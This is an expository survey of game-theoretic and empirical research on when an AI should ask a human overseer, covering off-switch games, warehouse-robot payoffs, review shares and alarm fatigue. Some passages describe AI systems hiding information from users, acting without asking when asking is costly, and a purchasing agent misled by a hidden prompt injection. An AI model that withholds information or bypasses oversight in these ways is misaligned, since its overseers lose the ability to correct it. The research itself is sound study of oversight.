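Suppose the user knows only the first digit of her version number. If it is 2, she lets everything run. If it is 1, the code is worth (1 − 5 − 2 + 3)/4 = −3/4 on average, so she stops it. The AI does best by asking every time, which gives an expected payoff of (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

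Suppose she knows the full number. If the AI still asks every time, she stops the code on version 1.0, where it is worth −2 on average, and lets it run on version 1.1, where it is worth +1/2. The expected payoff rises to (−2 + 3 + 3 + 3)/6 = 7/6. The AI can do better by running type A code without asking, which gains the +1 on version 1.0, where she would have stopped it, and raises the payoff to 8/6 = 4/3. The AI then asks half as often as it did when she knew less.

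When the overseer knew only the first digit, asking about type A code was worthwhile because it avoided a loss of 2 on version 1.1 and gave up a gain of 1 on version 1.0. Once she knows the full number, her orders allow the loss and block the gain, so asking about type A code only does harm.

Giving the AI better information can have the opposite effect. In another example, an assistant can try to fix all the bugs in a user's code but may introduce new ones. The user is equally likely to be a novice or an expert, and only she knows which. The code is equally likely to have few, some or many bugs.

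| | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Novice** | +2 | +3 | +4 |
| **Expert** | −4 | −1 | +2 |

Novices always let the assistant go ahead, and experts always stop it. An assistant that can tell only whether there are few bugs or more than a few should ask when there are few and otherwise act. Its payoff is then 10/6. If an upgrade lets it tell "some" bugs from "many", it should also ask when there are some. The payoff rises to 11/6, and the assistant asks twice as often.

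The payoff also depends on who holds the information. Suppose the AI and the human each see one of two random numbers, both either 1 or 2, and acting is worth +2 if the numbers differ and −1 if they match. The pair's best expected payoff is 3/4. If instead the human learns only whether the numbers differ, and the AI learns nothing, the expected payoff rises to 1. The pair now know less between them, but the human knows the one fact the decision depends on. The theorem allows for this by counting one situation as less informative than another only if it can be produced from the other by adding noise to each side's observation without mixing the two observations.

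### What a few extra messages do

Garber and colleagues show that partial communication can make the AI ask less often, even though full communication lets it ask every time. In an example adapted from theirs, with different payoffs, the AI sees which of three kinds of code it has written, and the user knows which of four equally likely machines she has.

| | Code X (10%) | Code Y (10%) | Code Z (80%) |
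|---|---|---|---|
| **Machine 1** | +80 | −160 | −2 |
| **Machine 2** | −160 | +80 | −2 |
| **Machine 3** | −160 | −160 | +3 |
| **Machine 4** | +160 | +160 | +20 |

Without messages, the AI should always ask. The user then lets the code run only on machine 4, which gives an expected payoff of 12. Running code Z without asking would give 11.8.

Suppose the AI can now attach one of two labels to its question. It does best by using them to distinguish X from Y, the two kinds of code that can do serious damage. No label is left for Z, so the AI runs it without asking. The payoff rises to 15.8, and the AI asks only 20% of the time. It could keep asking about everything by giving Y and Z the same label, but the user would then stop Z on machine 3 because it might be Y, and the payoff would be 15.6. With a third label, the AI can name all three kinds and should go back to asking every time, for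 a payoff of 16.6.

In the original construction, the middle case can involve arbitrarily little asking. In another of the games, letting the human send one of two messages raises the payoff from 1 to 1.3 and increases how often the AI asks from 20% to 40%, because the AI can learn from her message when a question would be useful.

Garber and colleagues trace all these results to one mechanism. The two sides choose a set of states in which to let the proposal go ahead, and they block it in all others. What they can see and tell each other determines which sets they can choose. Better information or more messages give them more sets to choose from, and the best one may require asking more or less often than before.

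### Asking more and doing better

The rate of asking is therefore a poor measure of how well the human is served.

| Situation | How often the AI asks | Expected payoff | Gain over always acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| File deletion, no messages | 50% | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| File deletion, AI names the code | 100% | 2 | 1.5 |
| File deletion, user names the version | 0% | 2 | 1.5 |
| Three versions, user knows first digit | 100% | 1 | 0.5 |
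| Three versions, user knows full number | 50% | 1.33 | 0.83 |
| Bug fixing, less informed AI | 33% | 1.67 | 0.67 |
| Bug fixing, better informed AI | 67% | 1.83 | 0.83 |

If an assistant asks less often after an update, the company cannot tell from that alone whether users are better or worse off. It would have to check which proposals the assistant now carries out without asking and how they turn out.

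People may still have reasons to want an AI that asks. Garber and colleagues point out that the payoff in the model may leave out some of what the human cares about, so a policy that maximises that payoff by avoiding shutdown may be bad. They also leave open how often examples like theirs arise in practice.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) is about corrigibility, an AI's willingness to accept correction and shutdown. It proposes rewarding the assistant for waiting for the human, with a weight so large that success at the task can never outweigh it. The assistant therefore asks every time, regardless of what either side knows.

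In the File Deletion Game without messages, this rule yields 1 instead of 7/4. The loss disappears if the assistant can also truthfully say which type of code it has written, as Nayebi's version of the game allows. Nayebi's paper also proves that corrigibility and benefit to the human are logically independent. It guarantees that its own design has a non-negative expected payoff for the human, assuming that she stops the assistant whenever her information favours stopping and that switching it off at the start has an expected payoff of at least 0. The design's expected payoff could still be lower than that of always acting.

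### When a helpful AI hides information

An AI that cannot explain what it knows may have another way to pass it on. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies a broader class of games in which a human and an AI share a payoff, each sees only part of the situation, and the AI's actions can affect what the human sees. An action interferes with the human's observations if another action would have had the same effects but given her more information.

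In the paper's main example, a user lists the available versions of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its graphics chips. She wants a version that works with her other software, but only the AI knows which ones do. The AI cannot send her a message, but it can remove entries from the list. Its optimal policy is to hide the incompatible versions. If three versions are available and only one is compatible, a user choosing at random succeeds a third of the time with the full list and every time with the filtered list.

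An AI can sometimes help a user by hiding information, which seems to contradict the rule that free information cannot hurt. Emmons and colleagues resolve the conflict by looking at the AI's whole policy instead of a single action. A list with entries missing contains less information than a complete one. But if the user knows that the AI hides exactly the incompatible versions, she can learn from the shorter list which versions will work, and she could not learn this from the full list. They prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies, one for the AI and one for the user, in which the AI's policy as a whole does not interfere with the user's information. If the AI can send unlimited free messages, it does not need to hide individual items either, though they note that real messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

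The proof assumes that the human responds optimally. If she does not, hiding information can help her even when the AI has no private knowledge to convey. Suppose she must choose between two settings, one worth 0 and the other equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A long manual lists the exact values, and a short summary identifies only the better setting. Emmons and colleagues model a person who makes more mistakes when the options seem close in value. With the manual, she often errs when the difference is only 1, and her expected payoff is about 3.86. With the summary, she always expects a difference of 4, the average, and her expected payoff is about 3.93.

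*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* finds another reason to withhold information. If a person treats an AI's advice as independent of her own evidence when the two partly overlap, she counts the shared part twice, and advice from a weak AI can make her decisions worse. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) presents a method for selective disclosure in which a policy chooses what to show a person but always leaves the decision to her. Emmons and colleagues suggest that assistants that filter what users see should tell them when this happens and let them override it.

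## What the human learns from being asked

An AI that cannot describe what it knows can still reveal some of it through its choice of when to ask. Garber and colleagues describe asking as implicit communication that can carry one bit of information. The user in their File Deletion Game could ignore that bit without loss, but the warehouse operator's order depends on it.

### An ask as evidence

Suppose the robot asks with probability h when the bracket is bad and with probability x when it is sound. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the bracket is bad, given an ask, is

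qh / (qh + (1 − q)x).

The table applies this to an operator who minds the harm, with q = 0.30. Tong works out the cases in the first and fourth rows, and the other rows use the same formula.

| When the robot asks | Probability of a bad bracket, given an ask | Value of the grasp to her | Her order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only when the bracket is bad | 1 | −840 | Stop |
| When it is bad, and for 10% of sound ones | 0.81 | −600 | Stop |
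| When it is bad, and for half of sound ones | 0.46 | −156 | Stop |
| Every time | 0.30 | +49 | Let it pass |
| At random, 1% of the time | 0.30 | +49 | Let it pass |

How much the human learns from an ask depends on the ratio of h to x, which is how many times likelier the robot is to ask when the bracket is bad than when it is sound. An ask made at random is uninformative, however rare it is. In the warehouse, a ratio of about 1.2 is enough to make the operator stop the grasp, because her prior already puts her close to stopping it. If only 3% of brackets were bad, she would need a ratio of nearly 17. If the robot then asked about every bad bracket and more than about 6% of the sound ones, she would let every grasp go ahead.

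### The human who judges by her prior alone

Tong compares this operator with one who does not treat the ask as evidence. The second operator may not know the robot's rule for asking, or her screen may present every request in the same way. When an ask arrives, she still puts the probability of harm at q, a rule Tong calls myopic.

If she lets the proposal pass, she expects (1 − q)f_1L + q·f_1H, where f_1L is the payoff of a safe proposal to someone who minds harm (+430 here) and f_1H is the payoff of a harmful one (−840). If she examines the proposal and stops it, the payoff is −c_ov. She therefore oversees only if

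(1 − q)f_1L + q·f_1H < −c_ov,

which rearranges to

q > q* = (f_1L + c_ov) / (f_1L − f_1H).

With free oversight, q* is 430/1,270, or about 0.34. With a cost of oversight of 40, it is 0.37.

At q = 0.30 she expects a payoff of +49 from the grasp, so she would allow it. The robot can see that the bracket is about to give way, but it also knows she would let the grasp go ahead. Asking would only lower the payoff from −840 to −940, so the robot carries out the grasp without asking, and the gain of 96 falls to zero. This happens even though both of them would prefer the grasp stopped and she has a button that would stop it.

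| Prior probability of harm (q) | Value of the grasp on her prior | Gain if she updates on the ask | Gain if she judges by her prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | +392 | 9.6 | 0 |
| 0.10 | +303 | 32 | 0 |
| 0.30 | +49 | 96 | 0 |
| 0.34 | −2 | 109 | 109 |
| 0.50 | −205 | 160 | 160 |

Harm that could be avoided still happens when b is above b* and q is at or below q*. Enough operators mind the harm to make asking worthwhile, but the proposal looks good enough on average that none of them would stop it. Above q*, the two kinds of operator produce the same gain. The operator who judges by her prior stops every grasp she is asked about, so the robot asks only about the bad brackets. At q = 0.50, she believes the grasp she is stopping is as likely to be safe as harmful, when it is certain to be harmful.

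Her gain therefore jumps from 0 to about 108 as q crosses the threshold. An overseer who ignores what an ask implies would do better if she were a little too pessimistic, although Tong's model does not let her belief differ from the truth. If 30% of brackets were bad but she believed the figure was 35%, she would stop whatever the robot asked about, and the pair would recover the full 96.

When oversight is free, q* is also the point at which she would ban long-reach grasps altogether. If she judges proposals by her prior, she corrects only the kinds she would have banned in advance. People usually delegate tasks they expect to go well, so the region of avoidable harm probably covers much of what they would hand to an AI.

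A robot may not know which kind of operator it has. If a fraction r of the operators who mind treat a question as evidence, asking only about bad brackets yields a gain of 126r − 30. The robot should therefore ask when r is above about 0.24, where the gain is positive, even if most of these operators would not treat the question as evidence.

### Deciding before the ask arrives

In Tong's game, the operator decides on her willingness to oversee before the robot can ask, and chooses her order only afterwards. Her willingness matters only if the robot asks, and the robot asks only if the bracket is bad. She should therefore make the first decision as though the bracket were bad, even though she has no evidence yet about this particular shelf.

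Many people find this kind of reasoning difficult. In *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory*, Esponda and Vespa (2014) ran a voting experiment in which participants should have considered what the other votes would be if their own vote were decisive. Between 50% and 80% of them behaved non-optimally, depending on the feedback they received. They had trouble drawing conclusions from hypothetical events but not from actual ones, and neither hints nor experience removed the mistakes. As an illustration, if only 20% to 50% of operators reasoned correctly about asks, the warehouse gain would be between −5 and +33 under the formula above, though the experiment did not test people supervising robots.

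Economists call people "cursed" if they know how often others take each action and how likely each state of the world is, but treat the two as unrelated. *Sequential Cursed Equilibrium* (Cohen and Li, 2022) illustrates this with a trading game. A player knows that a trade will either lose her 1 or gain her 3, with equal probability. The other player knows which, and has the opposite payoff, so he agrees only when she would lose, and she should refuse. If she treats his agreement as an unrelated coin toss, she values accepting at ½ × (½ × (−1) + ½ × 3) = +½, and accepts. Laboratory experiments on similar games find high rates of trade. If she sees him agree before she decides, Cohen and Li's theory predicts that she will realise what his agreement implies and decline.

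Tong's myopic operator ignores the ask at both steps. These findings suggest that real operators are more likely to go wrong at the first, and how much that matters depends on the cost of oversight. If oversight is free, an operator loses nothing by agreeing in advance to look at every request, and she can work out what a request means once it arrives. If oversight costs 40, she expects to bear that cost and let the grasp pass anyway, so she declines in advance and never sees the request she would have learned from. A system that lets people wait for a request before deciding whether to look at it would avoid this problem, whereas a setting that approves everything in advance leads to it.

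Practice in one setting may not help in another. *Cursed Rationalizability* (Cohen and Li, 2026) reviews evidence on the winner's curse, in which bidders overpay because they forget that winning means everyone else thought the item was worth less. Bidders make this mistake even when the stakes are high or they have moderate experience, and it fades only among extremely experienced bidders. Managers of construction firms, who bid for contracts as part of their job, did no better in the laboratory than students. An operator may still learn from the outcomes of many proposals, which a later section covers.

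### When a better-informed human does worse

Garber and colleagues study a similar person, whom they call *A-unaware* (A is the AI assistant). She decides from her own observation alone, ignoring the fact that the AI chose to ask. They consider her a realistic model of limited reasoning because, in experiments, people who cannot coordinate beforehand tend to think only one or two steps ahead. Her behaviour is also easy to compute, unlike the best pair of policies for two fully rational players.

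Giving the AI better information never lowers the payoff when the human is A-unaware. Her policy is fixed, so the AI can treat her as part of its environment, and the usual theorem about free information applies. But giving her better information can lower the payoff, as in this example with six equally likely states. The human observes something about the row, and the AI sees the column. Asking carries no penalty, and the AI can also switch itself off for a payoff of 0.

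| | Column A | Column B |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | +1 | +1 |
| **Row 2** | +2 | −3 |
| **Row 3** | −4 | −4 |

Suppose the human can tell only whether she is in row 3. If she is, she stops the proposal. If not, the proposal is worth (1 + 1 + 2 − 3)/4 = +1/4 on average, so she lets it pass. The AI does best by asking in column A and switching itself off in column B, which gives an expected payoff of (1 + 2)/6 = 1/2.

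Now suppose she can see the exact row. In row 2 the proposal is worth (2 − 3)/2 = −1/2 on average, so she stops it. She now allows it only in row 1. The AI does best by always asking, and the expected payoff falls to 2/6 = 1/3. The gain over always acting, which yields −7/6, falls from 5/3 to 3/2.

Her mistake is in row 2, where she counts the −3 in her average and gives up the +2 to avoid it. The AI was already screening out column B, so she would never have faced that loss. If she understood that the AI asked only in column A, she would allow the action in row 2 and the payoff would stay at 1/2. Garber and colleagues point out that an AI that could choose what an A-unaware human sees might have an incentive to give her the less informative view.

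### What makes an ask credible

Because the robot and the operator share a payoff, the robot has no reason to mislead her. If she stops the grasp whenever it asks, asking about a sound bracket loses an average of 0.5 × 430 + 100 = 315, and asking about a bad one gains 320. The robot therefore does best to ask only about bad brackets, which makes stopping the correct response. But the operator has to know that the robot follows this rule, and Tong suggests designing interfaces so that the robot's questions are either commonly understood to be credible or rare enough to be informative.

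A known rule is of little use if it does not depend on what the AI knows. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request. Some participants approved or refused each action. Others first wrote rules telling the system whether to allow, ask about or never permit each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but this group blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under the rules, participants had approved 133.

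These participants knew why the system was asking because they had written the rules. But a rule about deletions covers both those the user wants and those she does not. For someone who chose "ask" in all four categories, 7 of 13 prompts concerned overreach, compared with 7 of 18 for someone asked about everything, so a prompt was only slightly stronger evidence of a problem. The designs also differed in several other ways, and Yan does not attribute the result to any single difference.

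Research on alarms gives some support to asking rarely. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes how designers of safety systems set alarm thresholds very low to avoid missing anything, which makes most alarms false. Operators then trust the alarms less, react more slowly and respond less often, which is known as the cry wolf phenomenon. This is partly reasonable, since an alarm that is usually false is weak evidence. People who learn to discount such an alarm might also learn to take a more selective one seriously.

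*Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* compared two groups of 15 medical care providers. The group whose alarms were adjusted to the patient's condition received fewer alarms and responded to a larger share of them. The adjustment also made the alarms more relevant, so the higher response rate could be due to either change or both. Findings on drivers are more mixed. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored warnings that included false alarms, whether or not the warnings were fairly reliable. But some of the earlier simulator studies it reviews found that drivers complied about equally often at different false-alarm rates.

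If an AI can state its reason for asking, the human doesn't have to infer it. An operator who knew nothing about the robot's rule would only need to be told "The shelf bracket is cracked", provided she believed it. Current approval requests often leave out this kind of information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with how agents handle files and linked 31 of them to prompts that showed a command without its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine but doesn't show what the script would do.

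People who are asked without being told why may draw the wrong conclusion. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians cases of acute respiratory failure, which can have several causes at once. For some causes, an AI withheld its prediction and displayed "the model defers to you". Clinicians failed to give a needed treatment 42% of the time in these cases, compared with 31% without AI. They had all confirmed beforehand that a deferral did not indicate what the AI had predicted. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians still read it as the absence of a diagnosis. In an exploratory analysis, the rate of missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools in practice and by only 2 points among those who had.

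An earlier experiment had a better result. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked 198 people to spot animals in difficult wildlife photographs. Accuracy was 58.4% when participants saw only the photograph and 61.9% when a message said that the AI had deferred. They think participants took the message as a sign that the image was hard and concentrated more. In both experiments the AI handed over cases it might get wrong, whereas Tong's robot asks because it knows something is wrong. Neither experiment tests whether people would infer danger from being asked, but both show that being asked can change a person's judgement.

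An overseer who is asked about everything learns nothing from being asked, and may also pay less attention to each request. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that someone asked five times will read each request carefully, while someone on their three-hundredth routine approval will keep clicking approve.

### How far the result reaches

The region of avoidable harm depends on the operator being unable to check the bracket. In Tong's model, examining a proposal reveals nothing about the AI's private information, so the operator can learn about it in that round only from the ask. Suppose she could inspect the bracket at a cost of 40. Even on her prior alone, she would expect inspection to save her 0.30 × 840 = 252, so she would inspect the bracket, find the fault and stop the grasp. The gain would be 90, the same as for an operator who understood the ask. Credibility therefore matters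 most when the human has the authority to stop an action but cannot investigate it.

A link between the operator's type and the state of the bracket can also close the region. In the earlier case of the oldest racks, 80% of bad brackets are in front of someone who minds. An operator who minds and knows this pattern would put the probability of a bad bracket at 0.24/0.5 = 0.48, well above q*. She would stop the grasp on her prior alone, and both kinds of operator would achieve the full gain of about 172. If the people who mind worked near the newest racks instead, the problem would be worse.

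With more than two types of human, there is no single q*. Someone who valued the harmful grasp at −1,500 would have a threshold of 0.22 and would stop it at q = 0.30 without updating. In a varied workforce, only some operators would respond correctly to an unexplained ask, so the gain would rise gradually with q instead of jumping.

The human learns less from being asked when there are more than two possible states on the AI's side. Tong's robot has only one reason to ask, but according to Anthropic's figures, Claude Code stops more often to offer a choice between approaches than to get approval for an action. A user who sees only that such an agent has stopped can infer little about danger. The agent would have to label the dangerous cases separately, and the user would have to believe the label, which she has less reason to do if the AI's payoff differs from hers.

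## What asking and overseeing cost

Each question in the warehouse example lowers the payoff by 100, a figure Tong assumes without breaking it down. In a real workplace, the loss would be mostly people's time and idle machines. It would depend on how carefully the person looks and how many other systems are waiting for her.

### What goes into each cost

Freedman and Gleave point out in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* that a person needs time to listen to a proposal and effort to evaluate it, and that the robot has to wait until she finishes. She also has to interrupt whatever she was doing and return to it afterwards.

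Some of these losses, such as the interruption and the time the AI waits for her to respond, occur even if she approves the proposal without checking it. These belong to the cost of asking. The cost of oversight includes the work she does only if she oversees, which is reading the proposal closely, checking it and deciding what to do, along with any further time the AI spends waiting while she does it.

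Suppose the operator's time and the robot's time are each worth 20 a minute. A question that breaks her concentration for two minutes and leaves the robot idle for three costs 40 + 60 = 100. If she then takes a minute to examine the proposal while the robot waits, oversight costs another 40. If the robot can instead pick other items until she responds, the cost of asking falls to 40. The robot asks her about 30% of its proposals, so the gain over always acting rises by 0.30 × 60 = 18, from 90 to 108, even though the robot interrupts her just as often.

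### The Off-Switch Game with a fee

The Off-Switch Game shows that a robot with a rational overseer never loses by asking, but this result depends on leaving out all of these losses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the advantage of asking over the robot's next best option is the smaller of two quantities: the expected harm the human prevents and the expected benefit she lets through. Neither can be negative, but a fixed loss from asking reduces the advantage by the same amount, so the robot should ask only when the advantage is larger than that loss.

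They plot the advantage for a robot whose belief about the proposal's value follows a normal distribution. If the mean μ is positive and the standard deviation is σ, the advantage equals

σ · φ(μ/σ) − μ · Φ(−μ/σ),

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ the cumulative probability. The table gives some values for a mean of +10.

| Standard deviation | Chance that the proposal is harmful | Advantage of asking when it is free | Advantage with a fee of 1 |
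|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2% | 0.04 | −0.96 |
| 10 | 16% | 0.83 | −0.17 |
| 20 | 31% | 3.96 | +2.96 |

Without a fee for asking, the robot should ask in all three cases. With a fee of 1, it should go ahead without telling anyone when a proposal has a 16% chance of being harmful. The advantage of asking shrinks towards zero as the robot becomes more confident, so with any fee, however small, a robot that keeps learning what the human wants will eventually stop asking.

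Fees matter more when there are many decisions. Freedman and Gleave observe that people find it hard to judge long, complicated plans, and that a robot has less reason to defer to a person it expects to make mistakes. The robot could instead ask about small steps, which a person can judge reliably, but the number of questions then grows in proportion to the number of steps. If the fee is 1 per question, asking about each step of a 100-step plan adds up to 100 in fees, whereas asking once about the whole plan keeps the fee at 1 but makes a worse answer more likely. Freedman and Gleave expect that the best robot would usually settle somewhere in between, and would sometimes take an action of uncertain value without asking. They are unsure whether to call such a robot corrigible, since it would still shut down if told to.

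### Paying for each examination or for standing ready

Tong deducts the cost of oversight only when the AI asks and the human then examines the proposal. Overman and Bayati deduct it whenever the human chooses to oversee, even if the AI goes ahead without asking.

Neither paper compares the two rules, but we can apply both to the warehouse. With a cost of oversight of 40, Tong's rule deducts 6 per proposal, which leaves the gain of 90 worked out earlier. Overman and Bayati's rule deducts 0.5 × 40 = 20, because the half of operators who mind the harm have to be ready whether the bracket is bad or not, so the gain is 76.

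Under Tong's rule, the probability b that the operator minds must exceed a threshold that does not depend on q, the probability of a bad bracket. This is no longer true when readiness has its own cost. The gain becomes

Δ = q · (b · |f_1H| − c_ask) − b · c_ov,

which is positive when

b > q · c_ask / (q · |f_1H| − c_ov),

provided the denominator is positive. At q = 0.30 the threshold is 30/212, or about 0.14, only slightly above the 0.125 under Tong's rule. It rises quickly as harm becomes rarer.

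| Probability of a bad bracket (q) | Gain, paying per examination | Gain, paying for readiness | Threshold for b, paying for readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 90 | 76 | 0.14 |
| 0.10 | 30 | 12 | 0.23 |
| 0.05 | 15 | −4 | never worthwhile |
| 0.03 | 9 | −10.4 | never worthwhile |

If fewer than about 5.4% of brackets are bad, keeping an operator ready loses more than it saves, even if every operator cares about the harm. The robot still knows exactly when to ask, but the monthly cost of keeping an operator ready stays the same however few brackets are bad.

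Which rule fits depends on the job. Someone who answers messages between other tasks is close to Tong's case, while someone who has to stay alert in a control room is closer to the case in Overman and Bayati, who call their charges "cognitive costs". A company can also divide the deduction for readiness among several robots. If one operator could stand ready for ten robots at once, the deduction per proposal would fall from 20 to 2, and overseeing would be worthwhile even at q = 0.03.

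Penalizing readiness also gives the overseer a reason to learn where she isn't needed. Overman and Bayati trained an AI and a simulated overseer together on a grid with patches of lava, with a penalty of 0.1 for each ask, 0.1 for each step on which the overseer was ready, and 50 for each unsafe step. At first the AI asked on about half of the steps, and the overseer was ready on about half. As the AI and the overseer learned which regions were safe, both rates settled at about 28%. Under Tong's rule, the overseer would have lost nothing by staying ready everywhere.

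### How carefully to check

Tong treats the burden of an examination as fixed, and so do Overman and Bayati. But a person can look quickly or slowly, and will miss more if she looks quickly. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task herself or hand it to an AI and choose how much effort to spend checking the output. More effort finds more errors, but with diminishing returns, and each extra bit of effort is at least as burdensome as the one before. If she finds an error, she redoes the task.

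Write s for her effort, p_a and p_w for the probabilities that the AI and the worker get the task right, v for the difference in value between success and failure, and C_w for what it costs her to do the task. If φ(s) is now the probability that she detects an error and C_v(s) is the cost of checking, then checking is worth

(1 − p_a) · (v · p_w − C_w) · φ(s) − C_v(s).

The first factor is the chance that there is an error to find, and the second is the value of redoing the task once the overseer finds it.

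In their illustrations, Huang and colleagues set v at 14, p_w at 0.75 and p_a at 0.65. For a worker whose cost of doing the task is 2.5, redoing it is worth 14 × 0.75 − 2.5 = 8. Since the AI is wrong 35% of the time, finding every error would be worth 0.35 × 8 = 2.8. If checking costs s and detects errors with probability 2s/(1 + 2s), her best choice is s = 0.68, which finds 58% of the errors. She could find two-thirds of them by checking as hard as she can, but the extra effort would cost more than the additional errors found are worth.

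A better AI makes her check less. If it were right 90% of the time, she would still check a little. Once it is right more than about 94% of the time, even the first bit of effort isn't expected to save enough to justify it, so she stops checking. This is a sensible decision, not a result of inattention or misplaced trust. It also makes the cost of oversight harder to measure, because a company that sees its review times fall can't tell from the times alone whether its reviewers have become quicker or are looking less closely.

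The choice between doing the task and delegating it is even less gradual. A worker who does the task herself has an expected payoff of 4.5 minus C_w, and one who delegates it unchecked has an expected payoff of 3.1. A poor checker with a C_w of 1.39 therefore does all of it herself, with a 75% success rate, while one with a C_w of 1.41 delegates all of it, with a 65% success rate. This drop may leave an employer worse off if it loses more from failures than the worker does.

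In this model, the worker never rejects something correct when she checks, so her corrections do no harm. The warehouse operator, by contrast, may stop a safe grasp.

Huang and colleagues also show how to estimate these quantities from records, using data on clinicians reading chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. One clinician averaged 172.5 units of time per case alone and 116.8 with the AI (they do not specify the unit). Huang and colleagues attribute 106.7 of the 116.8 to checking and the rest to redoing cases where the clinician had found an error. If this is right, checking a case took 62% as long as reading it alone.

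The benefit of this checking was small. Counting a reading as correct only if it matched the experts on all 14 conditions, the clinician alone was right in 44.7% of the 38 cases, the AI alone in 36.8%, and the two together in 39.5%. The last two figures differ by one case, and the estimate that the clinician caught 9% of the AI's errors rests on that case. The division of the time is also an inference from the model, since a clinician who looks at an X-ray with the AI's predictions beside it may be reading it for the first time rather than checking the predictions. Huang and colleagues present the exercise as a way of connecting data to their model, not as a test of it.

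### How much to send for review

When a system takes thousands of actions a day, a company may decide on a share of them to review. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, imagine a purchasing agent that reads a supplier's web page containing a hidden instruction to ignore a rival's quotes. The agent overpays by 20%, and does so forty times before the monthly review. An error that nobody catches can lead to others, so they let the expected harm of an unreviewed action grow with the share of actions that go unreviewed. If a is that share, the expected cost per action is

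T(a) = c_r · (1 − a) + h · a · (1 + βa),

where c_r is the cost of a review, h is the harm an unreviewed action would do on its own, and β measures how far errors spread.

If errors do not spread, β is 0 and the best policy is to review everything when h is above c_r and nothing when it is below. If they do spread, the best share to leave unreviewed is (c_r − h)/(2βh), found by setting the derivative of T to zero, if that is between 0 and 1. The table uses their value of 1.5 for β and sets the cost of a review at 100.

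| Harm per unreviewed action (h) | Best share to leave unreviewed | Cost at that share | Cost of reviewing everything | Cost of reviewing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 78% | 72.8 | 100 | 75 |
| 40 | 50% | 85 | 100 | 100 |
| 80 | 8% | 99.2 | 100 | 200 |
| 120 | 0% | 100 | 100 | 300 |

Finding the best share of actions to review matters most in the second row, where reviewing everything and reviewing nothing are equally expensive. In the first row, a company that reviewed nothing would lose only 2.2 per action compared with reviewing the best share. In the third, it would lose less than 1 by reviewing everything.

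Darapaneni and colleagues offer the formula as a conceptual model and note that nobody has estimated its parameters. It assumes that a review always prevents the harm and that all actions are equally risky. Someone who reviews 22% of actions at random sees about 22% of the harmful ones, whereas the warehouse robot submits 30% of its proposals for review, including every harmful one. A company can gain some of the robot's advantage by reviewing a different share of each kind of action, as Darapaneni and colleagues recommend.

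Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, go further and decide separately for each state a piece of work can be in whether an agent should act or ask a person. They used a multinational company's records of about 250,000 purchases, from order to payment. A simulated agent learned from the earlier 80% of cases, then handled the rest by choosing whatever staff had most often done next. It passed a step to a person if the records contained fewer than 50 examples of that state, if the state usually involved a lot of money, or if staff had responded to it in many different ways. Pal and Bhattacharya measure the variety of responses by entropy, in bits, and vary the limit above which the agent asks.

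If a step taken by the agent costs c_A and a step passed to a person costs c_H, the expected cost of a case is

c_A × (steps in the case) + (c_H − c_A) × (steps passed to a person) + λ × (mistaken steps by the agent),

where each quantity in brackets is an expected number and λ is the penalty for a mistake. The second term is the expected cost of human involvement, and one can trace it back to the states that cause it.

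| Entropy limit | Steps per case passed to a person | Cases completed without a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 bits | 3.02 | 55.6% |
| 2.0 bits | 2.26 | 49.6% |
| 2.25 bits | 1.90 | 45.2% |

Human attention has diminishing returns here. Increasing human steps from 1.90 to 2.26 per case saves 4.4 cases in every hundred, or about 12 per hundred for each additional step per case. Increasing them from 2.26 to 3.02 saves only about 8 per hundred for each additional step. The first increase is worthwhile if the loss from a failed case is more than about 8 times the extra cost of having a person take a step, and the second only if the loss is more than about 13 times that extra cost.

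Counting steps can hide how often people have to get involved. In the full set of records, raising the limit from 1.5 to 2.0 bits increased the share of steps the agent could take alone from 53% to 72%, and the share of cases that needed no person from 7% to 50%. The second share rose so much because most purchases pass through a few common states, such as the creation of an order, which the agent had to hand over at the lower limit. If getting to know an unfamiliar case takes longer than making the decision, the increase in cases that need no person matters far more than the increase in steps the agent can take alone. Pal and Bhattacharya's formula gives every step a person takes the same weight, so it would not capture this difference.

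They also count every step a person takes as correct, but count a step the agent takes as correct only if it matches what staff did at the time. The completion rates therefore depend on the assumption that people make no mistakes, however many steps they are given.

### Several agents sharing one person

While a person answers one agent, the others have to wait. *When Should AI Agents Ask* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) cites an internal study at Anthropic in which employees dealt with competing requests from their agents and built tools to sort them. The paper also mentions OpenTable, a restaurant booking company whose customer-service agents follow escalation rules that the company can adjust when short of staff.

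In their model, a manager has several agents, each handling one purchase. Each agent lacks one piece of information, such as the longest acceptable delivery time. The missing information may be in the records of earlier orders, and if it isn't, only the manager can supply it. In each period, an agent can search the records, do work that doesn't depend on the missing information, or wait. It can also submit a question. The manager has a fixed probability of being available in each period, and when available can answer one question. While its question is pending, an agent can keep searching, and it withdraws the question if it finds the answer first.

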